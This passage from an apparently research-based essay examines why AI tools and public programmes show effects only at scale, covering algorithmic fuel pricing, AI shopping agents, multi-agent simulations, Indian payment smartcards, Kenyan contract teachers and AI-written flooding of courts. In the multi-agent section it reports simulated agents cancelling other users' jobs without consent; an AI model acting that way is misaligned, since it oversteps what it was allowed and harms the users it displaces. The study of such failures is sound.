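Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, randomly assigned 42 teams, with 316 employees, at a European technology services firm either to use an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge or to work without it. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks, meaning they had more working ties and exchanged knowledge more often. Compared with sales staff, technical support staff gained more as sources of knowledge but had a smaller increase in the number of projects they carried out.

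Some of this gain may have come from other employees. If an engineer starts asking a specialist who has the assistant instead of one who doesn't, the specialist with the assistant gains a tie and the other loses one, so the difference between them grows by two. The specialist with the assistant also has to spend time answering the extra questions. These results don't show how non-users fared. That would require leaving some members of the treated teams without the assistant, or comparing control teams that worked closely with treated teams to those that didn't.

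Randomising teams also makes estimates less precise, because people on the same team have similar results for reasons unrelated to the tool. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, 316 employees in 42 equal teams provide about as much information as 190 people randomised individually. For time in meetings, which teammates largely share, the correlation could be 0.5, which would reduce the equivalent to about 75 people. A firm with 50 licences to assign may reasonably prefer an individual trial, which would answer a narrower question precisely.

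In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on product ideas with or without AI, and either alone or with a partner. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The experiment assessed the participants' own work, so it couldn't show how giving one person with AI a job that used to take two would affect the people who later have to make or sell the product.

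Randomising whole firms also covers work that passes from one team to another, though it still leaves out effects on competing firms. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) took 515 fast-growing startups and showed a random selection of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. The trial tested information about AI rather than access to it, so it doesn't measure what happens when a firm gets an assistant. It does suggest that many firms haven't yet found the best uses for the tools they have.

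### Slow adoption or hidden costs?

That result supports a more optimistic explanation for the small effects in Denmark, which is that firms may need time to learn how to use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the situation to the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on training and reorganisation well before their productivity rose. On this view, the aggregate effects would be small even if no one had lost time to a colleague's AI-written report.

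The Copilot experiment also fits the slow-adoption explanation. In its last two months, only about 37% of licensed workers used Copilot in a given week. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use much better than the worker's previous work patterns did. Training and management may therefore matter a great deal. Danish workers who used chatbots daily, or whose employers provided encouragement, chatbots and training, also had no measurable gain in pay, which counts somewhat against slow adoption. But reorganising a whole department may take longer than the two years the Danish study covers.

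The pay data can't show which explanation is right, because pay would change little under either. But the effects on colleagues should differ. If adoption is just slow, the gains should grow as teams reorganise, and people who receive AI-assisted work should have no more to check than before. If AI use creates hidden work for colleagues, they should spend more time checking as soon as AI-assisted work starts to arrive, and more still as more people use AI. Both explanations could be true at once.

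To find out, researchers could randomly vary the share of users across teams, as in the French experiment, and keep time records for the people who receive the work. A firm with 150 Copilot licences could give them to everyone in 15 teams of eight and to two people in each of another 15 teams, and leave 15 teams without any. The teams without licences would be the baseline for measuring how much time unlicensed workers lose to their colleagues' AI use and how full adoption affects a team. The firm would also need to track each team's finished work, later corrections and total hours, preferably for more than a year.

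Some firms already make changes office by office. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a medical-device company in China that opened an AI assistant to all its non-production staff on the same day in March 2025, and later revised its rules on AI use at the level of its 46 branches. With the assistant, a salesperson can prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Each branch's total sales and hours would be a better measure of whether the company benefits than the time a salesperson saves.

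*Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial now under way, will include about 110 people working alone and 110 pairs, according to its registration. It will log all their communication and AI use until February 2027, and independent experts will rate the results. The logs could show whether one partner's AI use makes work for the other, but not what happens when an entire department adopts the tool.

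## Pricing software and AI shopping agents: effects that appear only when several parties adopt

Some benefits of an office assistant may appear only once a whole team has it, and a tool's harm to outsiders can likewise appear only once several parties adopt it. When a shop buys pricing software, the shop is the user, but its customers bear the consequences without having chosen the software. If only one of two competing shops has it, customers may notice no difference. Among German petrol stations, margins in small local markets rose only where every station seems to have adopted pricing software.

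### Adoption inferred from prices

Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, so researchers and competitors' software can follow every change. AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. It learns from past sales, costs and prices, including rivals' prices, and its developers say most stations let it run without human intervention. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station.

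Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. They measured how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week of the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were starting to promote the software.

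Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing anyway. The researchers therefore used what economists call an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but should be unrelated to local conditions. They chose decisions by the brand's headquarters, which may subsidise new technology for all its stations, and measured these by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

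The table gives the main results. The percentages come from a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study. The researchers grouped two-station and three-station markets together.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | about 15% higher |
| A single station, which adopts | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | no increase |
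| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

The stations without local competitors are an important check. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, their margins should have risen too. The same is true of most other changes a headquarters might have made at the same time, such as buying better equipment. An instruction to stop undercutting rivals is harder to rule out, because it would raise margins only at stations with rivals. The researchers also couldn't see which program a station used, so they don't know whether competitors had bought the same one.

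### Why one adopter changes little

Suppose two neighbouring stations together sell 2,000 litres an hour. Both start the day with a margin of 12 cents a litre, so each sells 1,000 litres and earns €120 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 10 cents, it sells 1,600 litres and earns €160 an hour until the other matches the cut. From then on, each sells 1,000 litres and earns €100 an hour, which is €20 less than before the cut. Over a 12-hour day, the first station gains from cutting only if the other takes more than four hours to match it.

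A station that cuts its price ends up €120 better off if its rival's manager checks the competition once, after six hours, but about €235 worse off if its rival has software that responds within five minutes. If neither station has the software, both have a reason to cut. If only one has it, the other has no reason to cut, but the one with the software can still profit by undercutting its slower neighbour, so the margin falls to 10 cents. The margin stays at 12 cents only if both have the software.

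Pricing behaviour in the German markets fits this account. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishments that hold a cartel together, though they know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company broke the law. Software can produce this result without any agreement between companies, and most countries' competition laws don't prohibit that.

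A vendor who tested the software at one station in a two-station market would probably find no effect on margins. A larger trial would still miss most of the effect. Suppose the vendor gave the software to a random 20% of stations, all in two-station markets, and that margins rise by 40% when both stations have it and otherwise stay the same. Only one in five stations with the software would have a rival that also had it, so stations with the software would gain 8% on average, a fifth of the full-adoption effect, and the others would gain nothing. The rest of the effect would appear only as the software spread, whereas in the hiring example users' gains shrank with wider adoption.

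Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents a model in which even one firm with faster pricing technology can raise every firm's prices. Comparing that firm with its slower rivals could miss much of the increase, for the same reason that comparing shops in treated and control villages failed in Kenya.

### When competitors share a program

In August 2024, the US government sued RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of these programs drew on confidential data from competing landlords, and their widespread use meant rivals based their rents on a common pricing model. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). With limited exceptions, RealPage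 may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. A monitor will oversee compliance for three years. According to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the software raised rents.

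Language models could align prices without any exchange of confidential data. Two shops that build their pricing on the same model may predict demand in similar ways and make similar mistakes. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) lists similar pre-trained models among the shared components that can make competitors' predictions move together. However, the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports that businesses and other stakeholders who responded to Japan's competition authority considered parallel pricing "somewhat unrealistic", because companies differ in their data and culture even when they use the same model. Those respondents may have an interest in saying so, but their argument is reasonable. It could be tested by checking whether prices align less when each firm adapts the model to its own data.

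### AI buyers and the sellers who respond to them

Customers can also use AI agents to read contracts and compare prices, which should help them find the best offer. A standard test would give an agent a fixed set of offers and count how often it chose the best one. But sellers write the offers and can change them once they know how the agents choose.

Ning (2026) studied this in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, using a simulated market with two subscription sellers. Each seller adds 0, 4 or 8 units of an artificial currency to its basic monthly charge. It also chooses whether to state the contract's rules directly, reorder the clauses, or use quantities that the buyer has to convert. This second choice never changes what the buyer pays. Each seller therefore has nine options, and Ning ran AI buyers on all 81 combinations in 48 scenarios with different fees, usage and service values.

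The two main buyers use the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. One writes a formula for each contract's total cost, and a calculator works out the totals and picks the better offer. The other receives the correct totals along with the contracts but makes the choice itself. Either buyer can also buy nothing.

Ning then calculated how sellers would respond to each buyer. To do this, Ning found the patterns of offers in which neither seller could profit by changing its own offer alone, and used the one that leaves consumers worst off. The consumer's gain in the table is the value of the service minus the payment and a small charge for computing.

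| Buyer | Best option chosen | Consumer's gain if all offers are equally common | Consumer's gain once sellers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 84.0% | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Correct totals supplied | 68.6% | 26.5 | 53.1 |

The calculator performs better on the fixed set of offers but 20 units worse once sellers adapt. Sellers facing the calculator add 4 units a month to their charges, while sellers facing a buyer with correct totals add nothing.

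Mistakes made with the calculator help to explain the difference. In one scenario, the contracts cost 166.8 and 288.0, and the services were worth 288 and 348. The model left terms out of the formulas it gave the calculator, which correctly computed them as 129 and 162. The model therefore chose the second contract, for a gain of 60 instead of 121.2. Such mistakes depend on how sellers word the contract, which gives sellers a reason to choose the wording carefully. Against a rival that added a charge of 4 units and reordered its clauses, a seller earned 28.2 by doing the same, 20.4 if it dropped the charge, and 17.7 if it kept the charge but stated the rules directly. When buyers had correct totals, a seller with directly stated rules earned more by dropping the charge (34.2 instead of 31.9).

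If a buyer never made mistakes, sellers would have no reason to complicate their contracts. But if a buyer still makes some mistakes, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a better result. In 12 of the scenarios, Ning also tested a buyer that read the contracts unaided but had much longer to reason. It chose correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the calculator. After sellers adapted, however, consumers' worst-case result was a loss of 4.3 units, compared with a gain of 18.1 with the calculator.

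Ning's results also show how a trial with a few shoppers could give the wrong answer. In 16 scenarios set aside for testing, a buyer using the calculator gained 26.5 units from offers that suited sellers facing calculators. A buyer with correct totals gained only 21.0 from the same offers, so a single shopper who switched to correct totals would lose 5.5 units if sellers didn't respond. If every shopper switched and sellers adapted, each would gain 52.0, which is 25.5 more than before. Most of that benefit comes from the better offers, and a shopper who kept the calculator while the others switched would still gain 49.8.

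This argument is about what can happen, and there is little evidence that it would happen in a real market. When Ning drew new samples from the 48 scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices, the advantage of correct totals ranged from −13.3 to 33.8 units. The sellers could not set an extra charge below zero, although they might have wanted to. Somebody would also have to check the totals, and if that cost consumers about 20 units per decision, it would cancel the advantage. A more capable model would presumably make fewer mistakes for sellers to exploit.

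### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

The pricing cases involve buyers and sellers, but conflicts also arise between users who want similar things from a limited supply. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four such settings, with 77 scenarios in all, and compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that served everybody. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested, with teams whose agents could communicate.

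| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding four users' code to a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

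In the fourth setting, users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one of them made a special request. Across the models tested, the single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that current models could do for one user at a time, so a user-level test would have given little warning of the failures that arose when several agents worked together. When teams shared a computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. In the group orders, other agents had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message when it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time, because it often ordered before the message arrived.

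A group's total can also hide harm to its members. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a manager who looked only at the total would approve of them.

"Worse" here means worse than a single agent serving everyone. The experiment has no version in which the researchers or patients manage without AI, so it doesn't estimate the effect of full adoption. It also doesn't mix people who have agents with people who don't, so it can't show whether patients who phone a clinic themselves would lose their appointments to patients with agents, although its general method could.

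### What simulation can replace

These experiments answer a complaint in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) that benchmarks don't respond to improvements in the system they test the way people, institutions and other AI systems do. The paper calls for tests in which the other parties adapt.

Simulation gives researchers control they rarely have in the field. They can run the same two petrol stations with no adopters, one adopter and two, whereas the German study had to compare different places and correct for their differences. Simulated markets also can't affect one another, so customers or workers moving between them can't distort the comparison. Some field trials would also be hard to justify. Giving competing landlords a shared pricing system in randomly chosen cities might raise thousands of people's rents, and the landlords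 could end up in court.

Researchers can also change the rules around the tool. Paliskara and colleagues told clinic agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information that came through other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the group orders, they reran failed cases with Opus 5. The agent honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns without changes, and in 73.1% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. The original 14-point gap between the clinic teams and the single agent was therefore partly a result of the researchers' choice of instructions and software, and it would be wrong to treat it as the effect of giving every patient an agent.

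The simulated parties may also behave too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents each chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. The agents all received the same evidence that A was working again. In all 24 runs of one version with Anthropic's Haiku model, all nine chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. An agent that expected the others to choose A would have done better with B, but the agents couldn't see each other's choices and, with identical instructions, had no reason to differ. The Danish job seekers who received similar recommendations crowded together in much the same way.

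Whether identical agents make a simulation misleading depends on whom they represent. If thousands of shoppers will use the same model, identical agents are a fair approximation and the crowding is a real risk. If the agents stand in for patients, landlords or employers, the simulation leaves out the differences in habit, knowledge and patience that would lead people to choose differently, so it may predict crowding that wouldn't happen or miss crowding that would.

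A simulation can also make the other parties too clever. Ning's method assumes that sellers settle on offers they can't profitably change, but real sellers might take years to learn which wording confuses an AI buyer, or never find out. They could also respond in ways the simulation doesn't allow, such as changing the service itself. In the simulation of hiring on Freelancer.com, employers' preferences at least came from their recorded choices, while Ning had to specify the sellers' costs and the value of each service.

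More computing doesn't solve this problem. Ning's main tests covered 31,104 decisions but only 48 scenarios, all from one generator, so more runs would make the averages more precise without making the market more realistic. The agent experiments also take a lot of computing. One pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, for the Opus 5 teams alone, processes about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write).

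Researchers can use field data to check which simulations deserve some trust. A simulated petrol market should show little change in margins with one adopter and a large rise with two, as in the German data, without being tuned to do so. If it does, it is more reasonable to use it for questions those data can't answer, such as whether competitors with different software would do the same. Simulations can also help researchers plan field trials by suggesting how many users a market needs before an effect appears. With a threshold like the one in Germany, a trial in which only half the stations in each market adopted the software could miss the effect entirely.

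## Payment smartcards in India and contract teachers in Kenya: how public programmes change at scale

When a public agency changes how it works, people outside it may react, as the German petrol stations reacted to each other's software. In India, a more reliable way of paying people for public work led private employers to raise wages, and most of the benefit to workers came from those employers. In Kenya, a scheme for hiring contract teachers raised test scores in schools where a charity ran it but apparently not where the government did. Meanwhile, the teachers' union was fighting the government's plan to hire thousands more contract teachers.

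### Biometric payment cards in India

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme offered each rural household up to 100 days a year of paid work on public projects. Wages often came late, and officials stole some of the money. The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to fix this with smartcards, which let workers collect their pay near home after proving their identity with a fingerprint.

The state introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts, which had about 19 million people by the researchers' count. It started with 112 and left the other 45 until later as a comparison group. In *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) report that the reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. Only 14% of the extra earnings came from the scheme itself.

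Suppose a household earned 10,000 rupees before the reform and 11,400 after it. Only about 200 of the extra 1,400 rupees would be pay for public work. Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* attributes around 80% of the total gain, or about 1,120 rupees in this example, to private employment. A survey of what the scheme had paid cardholders would have shown a gain worth 2% of their earnings and missed six sevenths of the benefit.

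### Why private employers paid more

In the season when the scheme was most active, private wages rose by 10% and private employment among registered households rose by 20%. Critics had expected higher wages to reduce employment.

Wages and employment can rise together when workers have few employers to choose from. Suppose one landowner does most of the hiring in a village, and each worker produces 150 rupees' worth of crops a day. Ten people will work for 100 rupees a day, and another five will work only for 120. If everyone gets the same wage, hiring 10 people at 100 rupees brings a daily profit of 10 × 50 = 500 rupees, while hiring 15 at 120 brings 15 × 30 = 450. The landowner therefore hires 10 people at 100 rupees.

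Now suppose the public scheme starts paying on time and in full, so nobody will work for less than 120 rupees. The landowner has to pay 120 however many people are hired, and does best by hiring all 15. The wage rises by 20%, employment rises by half, and the landowner's profit falls from 500 to 450. Workers' total pay rises by 800 rupees, of which 50 comes from the landowner's profit and 750 from the extra crops.

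All this can happen without anyone doing more public work, as long as the scheme is good enough that workers can credibly threaten to leave. A household that never uses its card can benefit too, because the landowner has to pay its members the new wage.

If many landowners had been competing for workers, the wage would already have been close to 150 rupees. A fallback worth 120 rupees would then have changed nothing, and one worth more than 150 would have reduced employment, as the critics feared.

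Muralidharan and colleagues found several signs that employers had this kind of power. The lowest wage workers would accept rose, the returns to owning land fell, and employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land. If wages had risen because public projects made farms more productive, landowners should have gained as well. Local spending probably played a part too, as it did after the cash transfers in Kenya, since the number of non-farm businesses and their employment grew quickly despite higher wages.

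### Why the experiment used whole subdistricts

If the state had instead given cards to a random half of the households in each village, landowners would have had to pay more to workers from both halves. The wage gain would have cancelled out in a comparison of the two halves, leaving little more than the 2% from the scheme. The researchers compared whole subdistricts, so most workers were in the same group as the people who hire them. The result is close to the effect of full adoption in an area of that size, and it reflects any gaps in how well the state distributed the cards.

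This works only if the area contains most of the market. Otherwise, as with the French towns, competition across its borders would make the measured effect too small.

The problem is much worse in a city. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Franklin, Imbert and colleagues, 2021) studies a public works programme that Ethiopia rolled out in random order across neighbourhoods of Addis Ababa. People in the programme did more public work and less private work, which left employers with fewer workers. But an employer in the city centre hires from many neighbourhoods and will raise pay for all its workers, wherever they live. Comparing neighbourhoods with and without the programme would miss this rise because it reaches both.

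Franklin and colleagues therefore combined the experiment with commuting data and a model of the city's labour market. They estimated that the complete programme would raise private wages by 18.6%. The random rollout provides good evidence of what participants did, but the 18.6% estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how employers and commuters respond.

### The same teaching contract under two managers

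The smartcard experiment in India changed how well an agency worked and measured how the surrounding market reacted. In Kenya, researchers had two organisations run the same programme, one of which was a government involved in a dispute over it.

Most teachers in Kenyan state schools are civil servants with permanent jobs. In 2009 they earned an average of $261 a month, and the government couldn't afford enough of them. A contract teacher costs much less and, in principle, keeps the job only by teaching well. Earlier, much smaller trials in western Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised test scores.

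In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would fund contract teachers. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the idea in 192 schools across all eight provinces. Sixty-four randomly chosen schools got money for a contract teacher under the Ministry of Education's management. Another 64 got the same funding under the management of the charity World Vision Kenya, and the remaining 64 got no teacher from the experiment. The ministry and World Vision used the same rules and offered teachers either $67 or $121 a month. The teachers started in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in English and maths in October 2011.

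The table shows the effect on the combined score in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Charity | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in 2011 only | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.11) | 0.03 (0.12) |
| Adjusted for each school's average score in 2009 | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.10) |
| Change in each school's scores since 2009 | 0.18 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.09) |

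Bold and colleagues prefer the estimates that take pupils' earlier scores into account. By those estimates, the charity's teachers raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's teachers had no measurable effect. The charity's result is in line with the earlier trials, so it is unlikely that contract teachers can't raise scores in these schools.

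The first row is a reason for caution, because without the adjustment the two managers did about equally well. In 2009, pupils in the government's schools happened to score 0.14 standard deviations above those in the comparison schools, while pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.04 above. The government schools' higher starting scores would hide a lack of progress. Bold and colleagues checked for tampering with the draw and for test questions that worked differently across the groups, and found no cause for concern, so the adjustment is reasonable. Even so, the difference between the managers is significant at the 5% level in the third row but only at the 10% level in the second, so the experiment gives moderately good evidence that the government did worse.

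### How the union and the ministry reacted

Under political pressure from outside the ministry, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers for the national programme in October 2010, nearly one for every state primary school. The pilot was four months old and its results were not yet available. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for the new teachers, sued the government, and eventually called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent civil servants.

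The teachers in the experiment were not part of this deal, but they may have expected a similar one. A contract teacher who expects the union to win everybody a permanent job has less reason to prepare lessons and turn up every day than one who has to earn a renewal.

Interviews with 111 of the experiment's teachers support this explanation, and also suggest that the ministry ran the programme less well.

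| | Government | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who felt that the union represented their interests | 38% | 15% |
| Average delay in paying salaries | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| School had at least one monitoring visit | 85% | 96% |
| Teacher was a friend or relative of another teacher or of a school committee member | 67% | 37% |

A badly run ministry could pay teachers late whether it employed 64 or 18,000. Each extra month of delay was associated with a test-score gain about 0.06 standard deviations smaller, so the government's longer delays could account for roughly a third of its shortfall. Hiring friends and relatives had no clear relation to test scores.

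The union's campaign, in contrast, was a reaction to the size of the national programme. Bold and colleagues estimate that the campaign explains about half of the shortfall. In the government's schools, scores improved by 0.29 standard deviations less where the teacher had contact with the union, and by 0.26 less where one of the 18,000 new teachers also worked at the school. About a third of the government's teachers had contact with the union, and about a third worked at a school with one of the new teachers. A third of 0.29 is about 0.1, roughly half of the shortfall of 0.16 to 0.20. The charity's schools showed no such pattern.

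This estimate is much weaker evidence than the comparison of test scores. Nobody randomised which schools the union visited, and its representatives may have gone where teachers were already unhappy. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the government's and the charity's schools did not differ significantly in this respect.

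Teachers' sense of being represented by the union can account for between a quarter and a third of the gap between the government and the charity. Bold and colleagues also point out that gains were about 0.2 standard deviations smaller for teachers who felt represented than for those who did not. That is close to the whole gap, but comparing the two figures directly overstates the union's role, because the share of teachers who felt represented was only 23 percentage points higher in the government's schools. This difference can therefore account for 0.23 × 0.2, or less than 0.05 standard deviations.

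### The programme that grew was a different programme

The contract also changed as the programme expanded. The 18,000 teachers got non-renewable two-year contracts, so they had no renewal to work for even before the union won them permanent jobs. The government also left out the training that had taught parents and school committees to supervise teachers.

Bold and colleagues had randomised several versions of the contract within the experiment, including some close to what the government later chose. The best version under government management combined committee training, the higher salary and hiring by the ministry, and raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations (0.15). The version most like the national programme had the same salary and hiring but no training, and its estimated effect was −0.25 (0.28). Each of these estimates comes from only four schools, so they are weak evidence that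 the government picked the wrong version. Without the adjustment for earlier scores, the −0.25 becomes 0.36 (0.40).

Predicting the effect of a larger programme from a trial assumes that the programme stays the same as it grows. This assumption is part of what statisticians call SUTVA, which rules out hidden versions of the treatment as well as interference. In the Indian example, the card stayed the same however many people had one, and only the wages around it changed. In Kenya, a forecast based on the charity's 0.18 would have applied to a contract that the government never offered nationally.

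### What randomising by area can and cannot capture

Landowners raise wages in response to workers in their own area, so with 157 subdistricts, researchers can observe wage increases in more than a hundred places and compare them with places where nothing changed. The increases should also grow with the number of people who gain a better alternative, so a smaller version of the reform gives some idea of what a larger one would do.

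Kenya's teachers' union was a single organisation negotiating with a single government. Its reaction was also abrupt. A few dozen low-paid teachers did not threaten its members' pay, but 18,000 did, and the prospect of hiring them was enough to start the dispute. Randomising by district would not have helped measure this reaction, because a national strike and settlement affect treated and untreated districts alike. Measuring it directly would require many countries with separate unions, or at least provinces that employ their own teachers and bargain with them separately.

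The experiment did not randomise scale either, since all 192 schools were in a country with a national programme, and many of the comparison schools also had one of the 18,000 teachers. The researchers instead randomised who managed the extra teacher. This was still valuable because it showed that a result obtained by a charity might not carry over to a ministry, and it cost little more than an ordinary pilot. Pilots of AI tools in public agencies could also randomise who runs them, with the developer's engineers in charge at some offices and the agency's own staff at others. Comparing the two sets of results would be a better guide to ordinary use than looking at the engineers' results alone.

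An agency can also respond within the area it controls. For example, a local court that receives more filings because of AI might change its own rules. A trial that randomises whole court districts could measure that response, but not a rule change that the national legislature or a supreme court applies to every district.

Some large programmes do not provoke resistance. Bold and colleagues note that Kenya's government successfully took over mass deworming of schoolchildren, which also began as a small experiment. They expect fewer problems with textbooks or school buildings than with contracts that depend on a credible threat of dismissal. In Chile, the teachers' union worked with the government on school reform in the 1990s and 2000s. Before expanding a programme, it is therefore useful to ask whether it takes something from a group organised well enough to resist.

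In India, the smartcards left landowners worse off. They might have accepted this in one state but lobbied against the same reform nationwide, and an experiment in 157 subdistricts can't show whether they would. National politics has since changed the scheme, MGNREGA, for other reasons or for several at once. On 1 July 2026 it was replaced by a new programme that guarantees up to 125 days of work instead of 100 (The Pioneer, *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force*, 2026). The new law also sets a wage floor of 300 rupees and moves 40% of the cost to the states (The News Minute, *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*, 2026). Nair (2026), in *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework*, describes a shift away from providing work in response to demand.

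The smartcards raised private wages because workers had public work to fall back on. More days of work and a wage floor could strengthen that fallback, but it would weaken if states short of money offered less work or if people could no longer get work on request. Given the smartcard results, private wages and access to public work are worth tracking. But since the new law took effect everywhere on the same day, no subdistrict remains under the old scheme for comparison.

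## Courts and public agencies receiving AI-written submissions

India's smartcards made it easier for people to collect money the state already owed them, while AI chatbots make it easier to ask for things, such as a refund, a benefit or a court hearing. A tenant who would once have given up on a disputed deposit can now produce a complaint in a few minutes. A user-level evaluation could measure the time the tenant saves and the quality of the complaint, but not the court's work in reading it or the extra wait for everyone else in the queue.

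Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of message that AI has made almost effortless to write, from tax challenges to freedom-of-information requests. The list also includes cover letters like those on Freelancer.com, but employers can ignore those, while courts and many agencies have a legal duty to answer the submissions they receive.

### More requests and longer ones

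Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "flooding" to mean an AI-caused surge in requests that substantially strains a public service. They call it quantitative if the agency gets more requests and qualitative if the requests become longer or more complex. The two kinds need different remedies. For example, a limit of one complaint per person would do nothing about the letters of more than 4,000 pages that some German social courts have received.

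Both kinds use up staff time, and the simplest model of a queue shows how quickly that can matter. Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a week and receives 90. Cases arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and the office deals with them one at a time. The mean time from arrival to completion is then

1/(capacity − arrivals) = 1/(100 − 90) = 0.10 weeks

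| Change | Arrivals a week | Capacity a week | Mean completion time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 5% more requests | 94.5 | 100 | 0.18 |
| Each request takes 5% longer | 90 | 95.24 | 0.19 |
| Both | 94.5 | 95.24 | 1.35 |
| 10% more requests | 99 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 15% more requests | 103.5 | 100 | No stable average |

A 5% rise in arrivals makes the average case take 82% longer because it uses up nearly half of the office's spare capacity. A 5% increase in the length of requests delays cases slightly more than a 5% increase in their number, and the two together multiply the completion time by more than 13. With 15% more requests, the backlog grows by 3.5 cases a week, or about 180 a year, until the office changes something. In an office that started with 70 cases a week, a 5% rise would only increase the mean completion time from 0.033 to 0.038 weeks.

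Most of the delay caused by an extra claim falls on other claimants. If arrivals rise from 90 to 91 a week, the mean wait rises from 0.100 to 0.111 weeks. The added waits of the 90 existing claimants total one week, while the new claimant waits only 0.111 weeks. A trial that gave a chatbot to some claimants and not others would miss this added delay, because both groups wait in the same queue.

A court case can take months mostly because each side has time to reply, and staff who fall behind can work late or read less carefully. The added workload may then lead to worse decisions without any measurable delay.

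### Eighty-four possible cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. An AI model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Further AI searches gathered evidence on most of these, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. To include a service, the researchers required

- a plausible way for AI to make its requests cheaper to submit,
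- evidence of a matching change in demand, beyond a trend in the number of requests alone, and
- a statement from a government source or a reputable outside source that AI was involved in the change.

Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Courts and other legal services made up 23% of them, regulatory complaints 12% and benefits 11%. In some German social courts, for example, the number of cases rose by 55% in 2025, which the courts largely attributed to AI-written claims. Most of the 84 cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, though in Brazil some applicants for disability benefit submitted fake medical certificates made with AI.

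Schmitz and colleagues classified 60% of the cases as quantitative and 90% as qualitative (longer or more complex requests), including 50% that were both. The qualitative share may be high partly because officials notice these cases more easily. A clerk can recognise a chatbot's style in a 40-page letter, but a short online form looks the same whoever fills it in. In 87% of cases, the strain came from AI-generated text that people submitted themselves. AI agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet visibly involved.

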